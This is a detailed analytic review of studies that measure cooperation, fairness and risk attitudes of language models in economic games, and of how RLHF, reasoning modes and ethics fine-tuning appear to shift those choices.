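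Real training also stops short of the optimum, since developers limit its length and reward models make mistakes. In Xiao and colleagues' standard RLHF runs, both tuned models stayed close to their starting points. Weakening the penalty from b = 1 to b = 0.1 only modestly reduced the variety of Llama-2-7B's text, as measured by entropy (from 1.05 to 0.92), and left that of OPT-1.3B, a smaller Meta model, almost unchanged. These runs measured variety of text, not of choices, but they are a reason not to read the 99.997% in the table as a forecast. However, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when a model cannot represent the ideal target, a weak penalty can drive it towards even fewer answers than the target contains.

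### Observations that would separate the sources

Log-odds are a better scale than percentage points for comparing training stages, because the formula predicts shifts in log-odds and these shifts can be added across stages. Suppose a base model cooperates 50% of the time, its SFT version 60% and its preference-tuned version 92%. SFT added 0.4 to the log-odds and preference optimisation added 2.0. A further rise of 7 percentage points, from 92% to 99%, would need a slightly larger reward difference than the 32-point rise from 60% to 92%.

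The three possible sources of a cautious or cooperative habit lead to different expectations:

| Main source | Pattern across the lineage | Result of an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Preference stage | Base and SFT models lack the habit; a large shift follows SFT | Reversing the judgements reverses the shift; a weaker penalty enlarges it |
| Example answers | The habit appears at SFT and changes little afterwards | New examples change the habit even with the same preference data |
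| Pretraining | The base model already has the habit and responds sensibly to payoffs | Different base models keep different habits after identical post-training |

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the difference between almost any two models can be written as the effect of some reward. A good fit between the formula and a single shift in choices would therefore not be evidence that the preference stage caused the shift. The prediction can be tested only if researchers measure the reward separately.

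Christian and colleagues also found evidence that a shift at the preference stage may not reflect the raters alone. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. The researchers trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on identical comparisons, then used them to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then persisted. Reducing it substantially took around 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then both models still differed from Alibaba's Qwen.

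One-word answers are very different from investment decisions, but a reward model could still pass on the leanings of the pretrained model it was built from, and these could look like the raters' preferences when the tuned model plays a game. Researchers could test this by training two reward models on the same comparisons, one built from Llama and one from Gemma, and using each to tune a copy of the same SFT model. If the copies then cooperated at different rates, the raters' preferences could not explain the difference.

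## Surveys of released chat models: cooperation and risk-taking

Anyone with an account can test a released chat model in an economic game, and many researchers have. Their results show how much the behaviour of fully trained models varies, and several of the researchers also give an opinion on which stage of training is responsible.

### Twenty-five models and ten cooperation games

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games measure cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. In these ten games, cooperation ranged from 1.5% of choices for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A trust index, scaled from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. The prompts used neutral letters for the options and shuffled their order, so a preference for a particular label cannot explain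 the gap.

People cooperate an average of 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and contribute 38% of their money in public goods games. Both figures fall near the middle of the models' range, but they are loose benchmarks because the models' figures pool ten different games, most of them repeated.

The 48-fold figure is less informative than it seems, because a ratio is unstable when the divisor is close to zero. If GPT-5 Nano had cooperated in 3% of its choices, the gap would have been 24-fold. The two models also faced different partners. GPT-5 Nano was one of 16 mostly cheaper models that played each other, copies of themselves and simple programs. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of nine more expensive models that played only the programs, with a single trial of each combination. One program always cooperates, another always defects, and a third, tit-for-tat, starts by cooperating and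 then copies the other player's last move.

How often a model like Opus 4.6 cooperates depends heavily on its partner. Opus cooperated in 93% of rounds after its partner had cooperated and in 4.5% after its partner had defected, and its partners cooperated 72% of the time. The partners of Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model from the same developer, cooperated only half the time. If both models' partners had cooperated half the time, the models' conditional rates imply that Opus would have cooperated about 49% of the time and Haiku 37%, a gap of 12 percentage points instead of 32. This correction is rough, because partners such as tit-for-tat respond to the model's own choices. Large differences between models still remain, since GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated whatever its partner had done, and the 16 models in the cheaper group ranged from 1.5% to 56.8%.

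The final round gives some idea of why a model cooperates, since the prompt stated when the game would end. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 47% to 1.5%. Both seem to cooperate for the sake of future rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when people typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time. Affonso suggests that some Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that they may instead fail to reason backwards from the end of the game.

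The survey's other main claim is that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its size does. Affonso supports this with averages and ranges, not a formal analysis of variance. Grouping the 25 published cooperation rates by developer accounts for about 40% of the variation between models, but assigning the developers' names at random would account for 25% on average, because there are seven developers and only 25 models. The comparison with size is harder still, because developers rarely publish the sizes of commercial models.

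Cooperation also changed sharply between generations from the same developer. In the cheaper group, Google's Flash series rose from 8% (Gemini 2.0) to 29% (Gemini 2.5) and then 57% (Gemini 3), while OpenAI's Mini series fell from 50% (GPT-4o Mini) to 39% (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6% (GPT-5 Mini). All six models were post-trained for chat, so post-training doesn't guarantee cooperation.

### What happens when models reason first

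Some of the lowest cooperation rates come from reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared five such models with non-reasoning counterparts, collecting 100 answers per game.

In their prisoner's dilemma, each player holds 100 points and either keeps them or gives them all to the partner, who receives double. In their public goods game, each of four players has 100 points and decides whether to put them all into a pool, which the experimenter doubles and shares equally among the players. They also used the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of 100 points to give to a partner who has none.

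| Without → with reasoning | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, public goods | Share given, dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning off → on | 100% → 0% | 64% → 0% | 50% → 10% |

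The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, though the drop was small for Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma to begin with. The Qwen result is the most useful for identifying the cause, because Qwen3-30B is a single model with a reasoning mode that users can switch on and off. With reasoning on, it went from complete cooperation to none, with no change in its training. GPT-4o and o1 are separate models, so other differences between them could have contributed to the gap.

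A prompt alone can have a similar effect. GPT-4o cooperated 96% of the time when it answered the public goods question in one step, but 33% of the time when Li and Shirado made it write out 15 steps of reasoning first. In a shorter example from their paper, the model compares the two options and ends with "maximizing self-interest", a goal that doesn't follow from the payoffs. Reasoning may therefore lower cooperation partly by leading the model to adopt this textbook goal, as well as by helping it work out the best move.

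Over ten rounds of the public goods game, four copies of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while four copies of o1 earned 740, so the lower cooperation rates are also not simply a result of better play. In mixed groups, o1 tended to earn more than its GPT-4o partners, as free riders usually do.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar divide in a longer game with rewards and punishments. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens, joined a group with or without sanctions, and decided how much to put into its group's pool, which was then multiplied by 1.6. Members of the sanctioning group could then pay one token to add one token to another member's earnings or take away three.

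Four conventional chat models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4. People in the experiment that inspired the game contributed 18.3. People relied more on punishment for enforcement than the models did, punishing 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while no model punished more than 0.88 times per reward.

More reasoning sometimes came with more cooperation in this game. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning-effort setting, 11.1 at the middle setting and 12.6 at the highest. Its earnings fell as reasoning effort rose, probably because its copies used punishment more. The highest setting had only one run, so the trend is tentative.

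Affonso's results are a stronger reason for doubt. Turning on reasoning mode barely changed how often Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated (about 40% without it and 39% with it) or how often Gemini 2.5 Flash did (29% and 27%). DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated slightly more than V3 (37% against 31%). This may be because the games were repeated, or because these models usually wrote some explanation of their choices even with reasoning mode off, whereas GPT-4o's 96% came from an answer with no written reasoning.

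### Generous offers, stakes and framing

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, neither player gets anything. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer should offer almost nothing. People usually offer 40 to 50% of the sum.

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, a University of Chicago working paper, gave the game to six models with stakes from $10 to $10,000. Average offers ranged from 7.5% of the pot for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B. The larger Llama-3.3-70B averaged 44%, close to what people offer, but that average combines very different offers. A regression estimates that, with a $10 pot and an AI responder, it offered 92% when playing for itself and 20% when advising a person.

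Araujo and Uhlig suspect that RLHF causes the excessive generosity by rewarding politeness. But many of the models' own explanations described a generous offer as a way to reduce the risk of rejection. Mistral-7B's, for instance, recommended keeping $1 and giving away $9 so that the other side would be likely to accept. If that explanation reflects how the model chose, the offer was extreme strategic caution and may have had little to do with kindness.

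Some answers could also come from misreading the prompt. It describes the whole pot as money "to distribute", but the required answer format uses "distribute" for only the responder's share. A model that enters $10 there may be reporting the whole pot. The researchers discarded answers whose two parts did not add up, which would catch some of these mistakes but not all.

Raising the stakes made four of the six models less generous. Llama-3.2-3B's offer fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the pot, while Google's Gemma 3 offered more and GPT-5 mini hardly changed. The effect may depend on the game. Li and Shirado found in preliminary tests of their public goods game that larger endowments modestly increased cooperation. Affonso cites *More at Stake* (2026) as further evidence that cooperation varies with the stakes.

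A proposer in the ultimatum game may share out of fairness or out of fear of rejection. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, removed the fear by using a dictator game in which a rejected offer leaves the proposer with the entire pot. Most of the ten models they tested still offered close to half. To turn such offers into a measure of preference, the researchers assumed that a player who gives away a share p values the outcome at

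v(p) = (1 − p) − a × max(1 − 2p, 0) − c × max(2p − 1, 0).

The first term is the player's own share. The number a measures how much the player dislikes having more than the other person, and c how much the player dislikes having less. When p is below one half, giving away another 1% of the pot costs the player 1% but shrinks the inequality by 2%, which is worth 2a% to the player. An even split is therefore best whenever a is greater than 0.5. The researchers added random noise to these values, since models do not always give the same answer, and then found the a and c that made the observed offers most probable.

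For eight of the nine models with estimates, *a* was between about 1.5 and 3.7, compared with less than 0.5 in the human estimates that Cook and colleagues use. The exception was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which often kept nearly everything. The method could not estimate *a* for Gemma 3 because it consistently kept the whole pot.

These numbers reflect a model's response to a particular prompt more than a settled preference. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving away about 1% of the pot when advising "Player A", but gave away 44% when told to take the role of Player A. Presenting the game as a currency trade moved several models towards giving nothing, although the payoffs had the same structure. People might do the same, since few would feel they owed an institutional buyer a fair share.

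### Measuring attitudes to risk

Affonso reports that 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking based on the game of chicken. Two players each choose whether to swerve or drive straight on, and they crash if neither swerves. A model might swerve because it dislikes risk or because it expects the other player to drive on, so clearer evidence about risk has to come from choices that don't involve another player.

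The second experiment by Cook and colleagues has a related problem because it doesn't separate impatience from risk aversion. Models received a series of job offers and chose between taking a wage permanently and waiting for something better. The researchers assumed that the job-seeker was risk-neutral, then calculated how heavily each model must discount the future to accept the wages it did. The average discount factors were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8, so a dollar in the next period was worth only 20 to 80 cents now. People are far more patient than that. But a risk-averse job-seeker would also settle for a lower wage, which would appear as impatience in this calculation.

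Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated risk aversion itself. They offered 12 chat models hundreds of choices between two investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation, and the models answered with a single letter. The researchers assumed that a portfolio's value to the model is

V = m − g × R, with R = m² + s²,

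where m is the expected return in per cent and s is the standard deviation. If g is zero, only the average return matters, and a larger g means stronger risk aversion.

A safer portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation has an R of 125, while a riskier one with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation has an R of 1,000. The riskier portfolio's return is 5 points higher and its R is 875 higher, so a model should prefer it only if g is below 5/875, or about 0.0057.

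A single choice would show only which side of that line a model falls on. To estimate g itself, Buchanan and Foster assumed that

log-odds of choosing A over B = k × [(m_A − m_B) − g × (R_A − R_B)],

where k is the strength of the model's response to a difference in value. A regression gives one slope for the difference in return (k) and another for the difference in R (−kg), and g is minus the second divided by the first. For the seven models with public weights, the researchers read the log-odds directly. For the five commercial models, they drew about 20 answers per pair. They presented each pair in both orders.

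All 12 models had a positive g, from about 0.003 for two of Alibaba's Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral-3-8B. In the example above, GPT-4o (g = 0.007) would tend to prefer the safer portfolio and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (g = 0.005) the riskier one.

These estimates imply fairly ordinary risk aversion. Economists often measure it as relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If the portfolio is the investor's entire wealth, the models' relative risk aversion is between about 0.6 and 2.3 near a zero return. With enough other wealth, a player this risk-averse would still stake everything in the Gneezy-Potters task, as some of Ouyang and colleagues' models did.

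Two models with similar values of g can behave very differently, because k varied about 40-fold across models. Llama-3.1-8B has a very low k, so in the example it would pick the safer portfolio only about 53% of the time despite its fairly high g. Gemma 4, which has the highest k, would pick the riskier portfolio roughly 90% of the time.

Buchanan and Foster also tested whether the choices were consistent enough to count as preferences. Every model favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk. The models rarely gave circular rankings, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst on this test, with consistent rankings in 86% of cases. When the researchers gradually improved one portfolio, preferences changed smoothly.

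The models did much worse when the researchers changed details that should not matter. When offered two identical portfolios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 almost always picked the one with the same label. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than both also changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. On an index where 1 means no change in the odds, scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4, whose score corresponds to a roughly 15-fold change. The models therefore rank clearly different portfolios fairly reliably, but the strength of their preference depends on which other portfolios are offered.

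The researchers then tried to train a model to have a chosen attitude to risk. They started with Llama-3.1-8B, which had a g of about 0.009, and set targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the log-odds that a chooser with the target attitude would pick one over the other, then trained the model to reduce the squared difference between its log-odds and these. On new pairs, the trained models had estimated g values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. The researchers report that both targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals. This is inconsistent with their standard errors, but the estimates are close enough to the targets for practical purposes.

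Both targets were lower than the model's original value, so the experiment shows that training can reduce risk aversion but does not show that it can create it. Buchanan and Foster also trained the model on exact odds rather than preference judgements, and their "base" model was already a chat model. Ordinary post-training may well alter risk aversion too, but this experiment cannot show where Llama's original value of 0.009 came from.

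### From measured preferences to play

Comparisons across the surveys suggest that estimates like these often don't help predict how the same models play other games, so they may not capture stable traits.

In tests by Li and Shirado, DeepSeek-V3 gave away 49% of its points in the dictator game but cooperated only three times in 100 in the prisoner's dilemma. Its preferences may have been the same in both games, because a player's choice in the prisoner's dilemma also depends on what it expects its partner to do.

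A fair-minded player may still defect in this prisoner's dilemma if they are pessimistic about their partner. In the formula from Cook and colleagues, a = 0.5 is just enough to make an even split as good as keeping everything. Suppose a player has this value and doesn't mind having less than others. If both players cooperate, each ends with 200 points, and if both defect, each keeps 100. A lone defector ends with 300 and the partner with nothing, but the 300-point lead lowers this player's utility by 150, to 150. If the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 200q and defecting is worth 150q + 100(1 − q), so cooperating is better only if q is above two thirds. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to predict its partner's move would help show whether pessimism explains its choices.

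Llama-3.3-70B's results are harder to explain. It contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens in the game run by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, more than any other model they tested, yet it cooperated in only 20% of its choices in Affonso's ten games. Its trust index was 0.59, slightly above the average for the Claude models. It also cooperated more often after a partner defected (22%) than after a partner cooperated (14%), which is the opposite of reciprocity. The first game allowed rewards and punishments, which may account for some of the model's generosity there, but a single "cooperativeness" score would not predict all these results.

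Too few models appear in both the risk and cooperation surveys to test properly whether the two traits are related. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o Mini both have an estimated g of 0.004, and they cooperated 40% and 50% of the time, respectively. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is slightly more risk-averse, at 0.005, and cooperated 71% of the time. Within Affonso's survey, cooperative models did not demand less than others in bargaining games. To learn how a model will behave in a joint investment, it is safer to test it in one than to rely on its choices between portfolios.

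### Does RLHF explain cooperative chat models?

RLHF might explain GPT-4o's 95% cooperation rate if raters reward considerate answers. In a more careful version of this argument, Affonso suggests that models from different developers may differ in cooperation because each developer has its own approach to post-training. The models perform similarly in competitive games, perhaps because they learned the same logic and mathematics from similar pretraining text.

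This is a reasonable hypothesis, but none of these surveys includes the base and SFT models needed to test it, and developers differ in many ways besides their use of preferences. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's Claude models explain their choices in similar ways because of constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles. Shared pretraining text could also explain the similarity, and Affonso acknowledges that the survey cannot identify the cause.

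The argument also depends on the choice of chat models. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated, and GPT-5 mini offered less than a tenth of the pot in the ultimatum game. Qwen3-30B can switch between full cooperation and none without any further training. Low cooperation in such models therefore doesn't necessarily mean that RLHF made them cooperative and later training in reasoning reversed the effect, though that may be true of o1.

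Reasoning also cannot explain the difference between Gemini 2.0 Flash's results in the two experiments that used it, because its reasoning mode was not on in either. The model cooperated 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating meant giving points to a partner, and 8% of the time in Affonso's repeated games, where the options were labeled with neutral letters.

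## Experiments that fine-tune a model to be harmless, helpful and honest, then test its investments

Surveys of finished chat models can't show where caution comes from, but researchers can train a model further and see whether its choices change. Few have tried this with risk, and *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) describes the effect of fine-tuning and RLHF on attitudes to risk as "underexplored". One exception is Ouyang and colleagues, who surveyed 50 models, then fine-tuned five models on harmless, helpful and honest answers, and concluded that such training makes models more risk-averse. The training clearly changed the models' choices, but it is much less clear that the ethical content of the answers caused the change.

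### Fifty models and five measures of risk-taking

Besides the Gneezy-Potters and Eckel-Grossman gambles, the survey had three other tasks. Each model described itself as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving, rated its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and divided $100 between a stock-market fund and Treasury bonds by giving a score from 0 (no stocks) to 10 (all stocks). The prompt gave stocks an average return of 9.08% a year with a standard deviation of 17.93%, and bonds an average return of 4.25% with a standard deviation of 1.98%. The researchers asked each question 100 times, and repeated the two gambles and the investment task with 10 and 100 times as much money.

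In the Gneezy-Potters task, average stakes ranged from $0 for two of Google's Gemma 2 models to $9.56 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The mean across all 50 models was $4.34.

The models kept roughly the same order as the sums grew. For stocks, the original ranking explained 73% of the variation in ranks with 10 times the money and 95% with 100 times. For the two gambles, it explained between 45% and 64%. The order was easier to keep for stocks because models answered on the same 0-to-10 scale whatever the sum.

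Ouyang and colleagues take this as evidence that each model has a stable "risk persona", although a model can be consistent across sums of money without being consistent across tasks. Over the 50 published averages, the correlation between the Gneezy-Potters stake and the Eckel-Grossman choice is about −0.06, and the correlation between the stake and the stock allocation is about 0.3. Gemma 2 9B, for example, staked nothing on the gamble but put 70% of its money into stocks. In another test of consistency, the researchers found that a model's description of itself predicted its answers in the other four tasks, although in most tasks only one of the two labels, risk-averse or risk-loving, had a significant effect.

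Some of the disagreement between tasks probably comes from poor measurement. OpenAI's o1-preview staked $4.10 on average with a standard deviation of $4.85, which is almost the largest possible for that average, so nearly all its stakes must have been close to $0 or $10. A model would produce this pattern if it calculated the expected value each time but sometimes mistook the prize for the total payout. Yi-6B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, had a standard deviation of $6.46, which is impossible unless some of its stakes exceeded the $10 it had. Two Llama 3.2 models of different sizes have identical averages and standard deviations in three tasks, which looks like a copying error.

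The researchers also compared the models' attitudes to risk with a public safety ranking by the company Enkrypt AI. Safer models tended to be more cautious, but safety rank accounted for less than 10% of the variation (R-squared was 0.09 for the self-rating and 0.08 for stocks). Even if the link had been strong, the researchers would have needed an experiment to explain it.

### Fine-tuning Mistral on 178 pairs of answers

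Ouyang and colleagues took their training data from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models. The part they used has 58 questions about harmlessness, 59 about helpfulness and 61 about honesty, each with a good and a bad answer. In one, a user asks how to make a bomb, and the good answer is a refusal. In a helpfulness question from the appendix to the 2024 version of their paper, a user wants to download a file from a Unix terminal. The good answer gives a command, and the bad one suggests opening a web browser.

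The researchers worked mainly with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small chat model from Mistral AI, because they considered it lightly aligned. They fine-tuned one version on each of the three sets of questions and a fourth on all 178 questions.

| Version of Mistral | Self-rating (0–10) | Gneezy-Potters stake (of $10) | Eckel-Grossman option (A = 1, F = 6) | Stock allocation (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
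| Original | 6.28 | 5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Harmless | 6.27 | 3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 |
| Helpful | 7.02 | 4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
| Honest | 6.03 | 3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 |
| All three | 4.05 | 1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

The version trained on all three sets was more cautious than the original on every measure, and with $100 or $1,000 it staked nothing. The other versions' results fit the paper's conclusion less well. Training on helpfulness or honesty reduced the stake in the gamble but increased the allocation to stocks. The helpful version also rated itself more willing to take risks than the original did, yet all four tuned versions called themselves risk-averse in 100 out of 100 answers.

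It is uncertain how much these self-descriptions changed, because the paper gives two different accounts of the original model. In the survey, 54% of its answers were "risk-neutral" and 4% were "risk-loving", but the experiment's results list 54 risk-loving answers and no risk-neutral ones.

To compare the size of the changes across tasks, we can convert them to relative risk aversion, the scale on which logarithmic utility is 1. Call it g, and suppose that the money in each task is all the player has. For stocks, a standard formula from portfolio theory gives the best share to hold (treating bonds as riskless):

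share in stocks = (difference in average return) / (g × variance of stock returns) = 0.0483 / (0.0321 × g) ≈ 1.5/g.

The original model's allocation of 58% then implies a g of 2.6, and the fully tuned model's 35% implies 4.3. Inferring g the same way from the average Gneezy-Potters stakes gives 0.12 for the original model and 0.6 for the fully tuned one. The fully tuned model always chose option B in the Eckel-Grossman task, which implies a g between 1.2 and 3.5.

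The fully tuned model is less risk-averse than a player with logarithmic utility in one task and about four times as risk-averse as that player in another. Ouyang and colleagues write that alignment effectively raises a model's risk-aversion parameter. Alignment did make this model's choices safer in all three money tasks, but no single value of the parameter fits all three.

### Telling the models to love risk

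The researchers then tested whether a prompt could undo the change. They told each version that it was a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse agent and repeated the tasks. The original Mistral staked $8.76 when told it was risk-loving, $7.16 when risk-neutral and $1.78 when risk-averse. The fully tuned version staked nothing in all three cases. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that alignment creates a lasting bias towards caution that instructions cannot easily override.

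In the Eckel-Grossman task, the fully tuned model chose option B every time, even when the prompt told it to be risk-averse and option A offered a certain 28. A lasting aversion to risk would explain why a model ignores an instruction to take more risk, but not why it ignores an instruction to take less. The model seems instead to have settled on one answer to this question. It could still follow the instruction to some extent, since its self-rating ranged from 4.08 when told to be risk-averse to 6.22 when told to be risk-loving.

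The harmless version followed the instructions best. It staked $9.00 when told to love risk and $0.10 when told to avoid it, and its average Eckel-Grossman choice moved from 5.37 to 1.00. If learning to refuse dangerous requests had made a model permanently cautious with money, this version should have been among the hardest to shift, because its training questions had the most to do with danger.

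### An estimate from five models

Ouyang and colleagues gave the same full set of training pairs to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They then combined the results for all five models in a regression:

change in risk-taking = constant + slope × change in ethics score.

The ethics score is the percentage of questions on which a model gives the good answer. In the Gneezy-Potters task the slope was −0.081, so an ethics score 10 percentage points higher went with a stake 81 cents lower, which is about 8% of the $10. For stocks, the same gain went with a score 0.26 lower on the ten-point scale. The paper's headline estimate, that a 10% increase in ethics reduces risk appetite by 2 to 8%, comes from these two results. The Eckel-Grossman estimate was half an option, which is 10% of the distance from A to F, so even the upper end of the range depends on how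 one converts the scales.

Averaged over the three sets of questions, the ethics score rose by 47 percentage points for Mistral, 37 for Llama, 20 for Qwen and 11 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and fell by 2 for GPT-4o. The regression uses between 2,131 and 2,500 answers per task but only these five values of the change in ethics, so the design-effect problem is severe and the result is close to a line drawn through five points. The researchers allowed for this by clustering their standard errors by model, but with only five clusters such standard errors are usually too small.

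A larger problem is that the researchers gave all five models the same training, rather than deliberately making some more ethical than others. The differences arose because some models had more room to improve or changed more easily. Mistral, Llama and Qwen are small, and any fine-tuning may greatly change both a small model's stakes and its ethics score. The slope would then be negative even if ethics had no effect on risk-taking.

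The ethics score may also be unreliable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The original Mistral scored 56% on harmlessness, 50% on helpfulness and 47% on honesty, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 52%, 59% and 49%. Meta had trained Llama extensively as a chat model, so it is unlikely to have had no preference between refusing to explain bomb-making and agreeing to do so. Both models probably coped badly with the test's format, and part of their apparent gain in ethics probably came from learning that format.

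The scores of the four models other than Mistral also correspond to whole numbers out of 58, 59 or 61, the sizes of the full question sets. For instance, Llama scored 93.10% on harmlessness after training, which is 54 out of 58. Unless the researchers rotated which questions they held back, they scored these models partly on questions from the training data.

### Forecasts of corporate investment

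To test whether the change mattered in practice, Ouyang and colleagues repeated a study by Jha and colleagues, who had used ChatGPT to predict companies' capital spending from quarterly earnings calls between managers and investors. They divided transcripts for S&P 500 companies from 2015 to 2019 into chunks of under 2,000 words. For each chunk, Mistral predicted how the company's capital spending would change over the next year. A substantial increase scored 1, an increase 0.5, no change 0, a decrease −0.5 and a substantial decrease −1. The researchers averaged the scores for each call, which gave 9,348 forecasts for each version of the model.

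The original model's average score was 0.124, and the fully tuned model's was 0.001. Ouyang and colleagues read this as excessive caution that could lead companies to underinvest. But a pessimistic forecaster would predict cuts, while at least half of the fully tuned model's scores were zero. The prompt instructed the model to answer "no information is provided", which also scored zero, when a passage did not mention capital spending. Many passages in an earnings call don't mention it, so some of the zeros may have been correct.

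The researchers next tested how well the scores predicted actual spending two quarters later. Training on one principle improved the predictions. The coefficient was 0.06 for the original model and between 0.40 and 0.53 for the versions trained only to be harmless, helpful or honest. For the fully tuned version it was 0.30 and not statistically significant. These coefficients exaggerate the differences, because the tuned models' scores varied much less. A score one standard deviation higher went with about 0.007 more investment for the original model and 0.020 more for the harmless and helpful versions, on a scale where the average company invests 0.89. The full regression explained 87.3% of the variation in investment whichever version supplied the scores.

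A further test undermines the link with ethics. The researchers gave 500 transcripts to the original and fully tuned versions of all five models, asking them to answer as an outside investor or as a manager of the company. The originals gave positive scores in both roles, and the tuned versions gave scores near zero. This was true even of GPT-4o, whose ethics score had not risen and whose risk-taking had hardly changed. Something about the training other than an increase in measured ethics must have altered GPT-4o's forecasts.

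### Would any fine-tuning have done the same?

Ouyang and colleagues compare each tuned version with the original model, so the difference includes every effect of brief additional training. The obvious control would be a model fine-tuned on 178 neutral answers of the same length and tone, on topics such as cooking or geography, but they describe no such model.

The helpful version is the closest to a control, since its training data included innocuous questions like the one about the Unix command. This training alone moved Mistral's average Eckel-Grossman choice from 4.50 to 2.00, as far as training on all three principles did. In the Gneezy-Potters task, the combined training had a much larger effect than training on any one principle. The principles might reinforce one another, or the difference might come from using three times as much training data.

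The researchers make two arguments against simpler explanations. The first addresses the possibility that a model might have learned to avoid anything described as risky because the word "risk" appears in some of the harmlessness questions. The word is absent from the helpfulness and honesty questions, and training on those also made Mistral more cautious. An appendix to the 2024 version supports this with a broader check, in which human reviewers judged 48 of the 58 harmlessness questions to be related to risk and none of the others. The argument works for the two gambles but fails for stocks, where training on helpfulness or honesty made Mistral bolder.

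They also argue that fine-tuning left the models' general abilities largely intact. On a set of questions meant to measure IQ, GPT-4o and Mistral each lost 4 percentage points, while Llama gained 4, GPT-3.5 Turbo 5 and Qwen 8. This is good evidence that the training did not simply break the models. But other abilities were less stable. Mistral's score fell from 33% to 10% on riddles and from 70% to 17% on questions about sentiment.

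Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the drop in sentiment may have made Mistral more pessimistic. But the test counts correct answers, and a model can get sentiment questions wrong without being pessimistic. The scoring may also have contributed to the drop, because a question counted as correct if any of five attempts was right. With three possible labels, a model that guesses at random on each attempt will succeed 87% of the time, compared with a third of the time if it repeats its first guess. Fine-tuning removed all the variation from Mistral's Eckel-Grossman choices, and a similar loss of variation in its sentiment answers could have lowered its score.

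Refusals add some uncertainty too. When a model declined to name a stake in the Gneezy-Potters task, the researchers filled the gap with that model's average. If a model answers only 25 of 100 prompts, filling in the other 75 this way leaves its average unchanged but halves the standard deviation, and a standard error based on 100 answers is a quarter of its proper size. Ouyang and colleagues describe refusals as rare in the survey. After fine-tuning, some models refused more often, and the researchers raised the number of trials for the regression from 100 to 500. About 15% of the Gneezy-Potters answers are still missing from the regression.

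### The zero-gain gamble in the 2024 version

The first version of the study had a flaw that the later version corrected. Ouyang and colleagues used the bet described earlier, an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it, instead of the Gneezy-Potters odds. The bet's expected gain is zero and its variance is the square of the stake, so a larger stake adds risk without raising the expected gain. Even a slightly risk-averse player should therefore stake nothing.

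The starting model staked $6.98 on average, the helpful version $4.98, the honest version $4.62 and the fully tuned version $1.82. The harmless version staked exactly $5 every time, perhaps because half the endowment is a natural answer when no answer is good. The researchers interpreted the drop from $6.98 to $1.82 as a marked shift towards risk aversion, but even $1.82 is too much for a risk-averse player. Fine-tuning changed the answers, but the results don't establish how much risk aversion it produced, if any.

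The same version included a choice between stocks and Treasury notes, with different historical returns in each prompt. When the returns came from periods outside recessions, the starting model put 54% into stocks and the fully tuned model put in 35%. When they came from recessions, the starting model put in 43% and the fully tuned model 4%. Ouyang and colleagues present the 4% as a sign of strong risk aversion. But if stocks earned less than Treasury notes in the recession figures, a risk-neutral investor would also have avoided stocks, and the fully tuned model would have used the information better than the starting model did.

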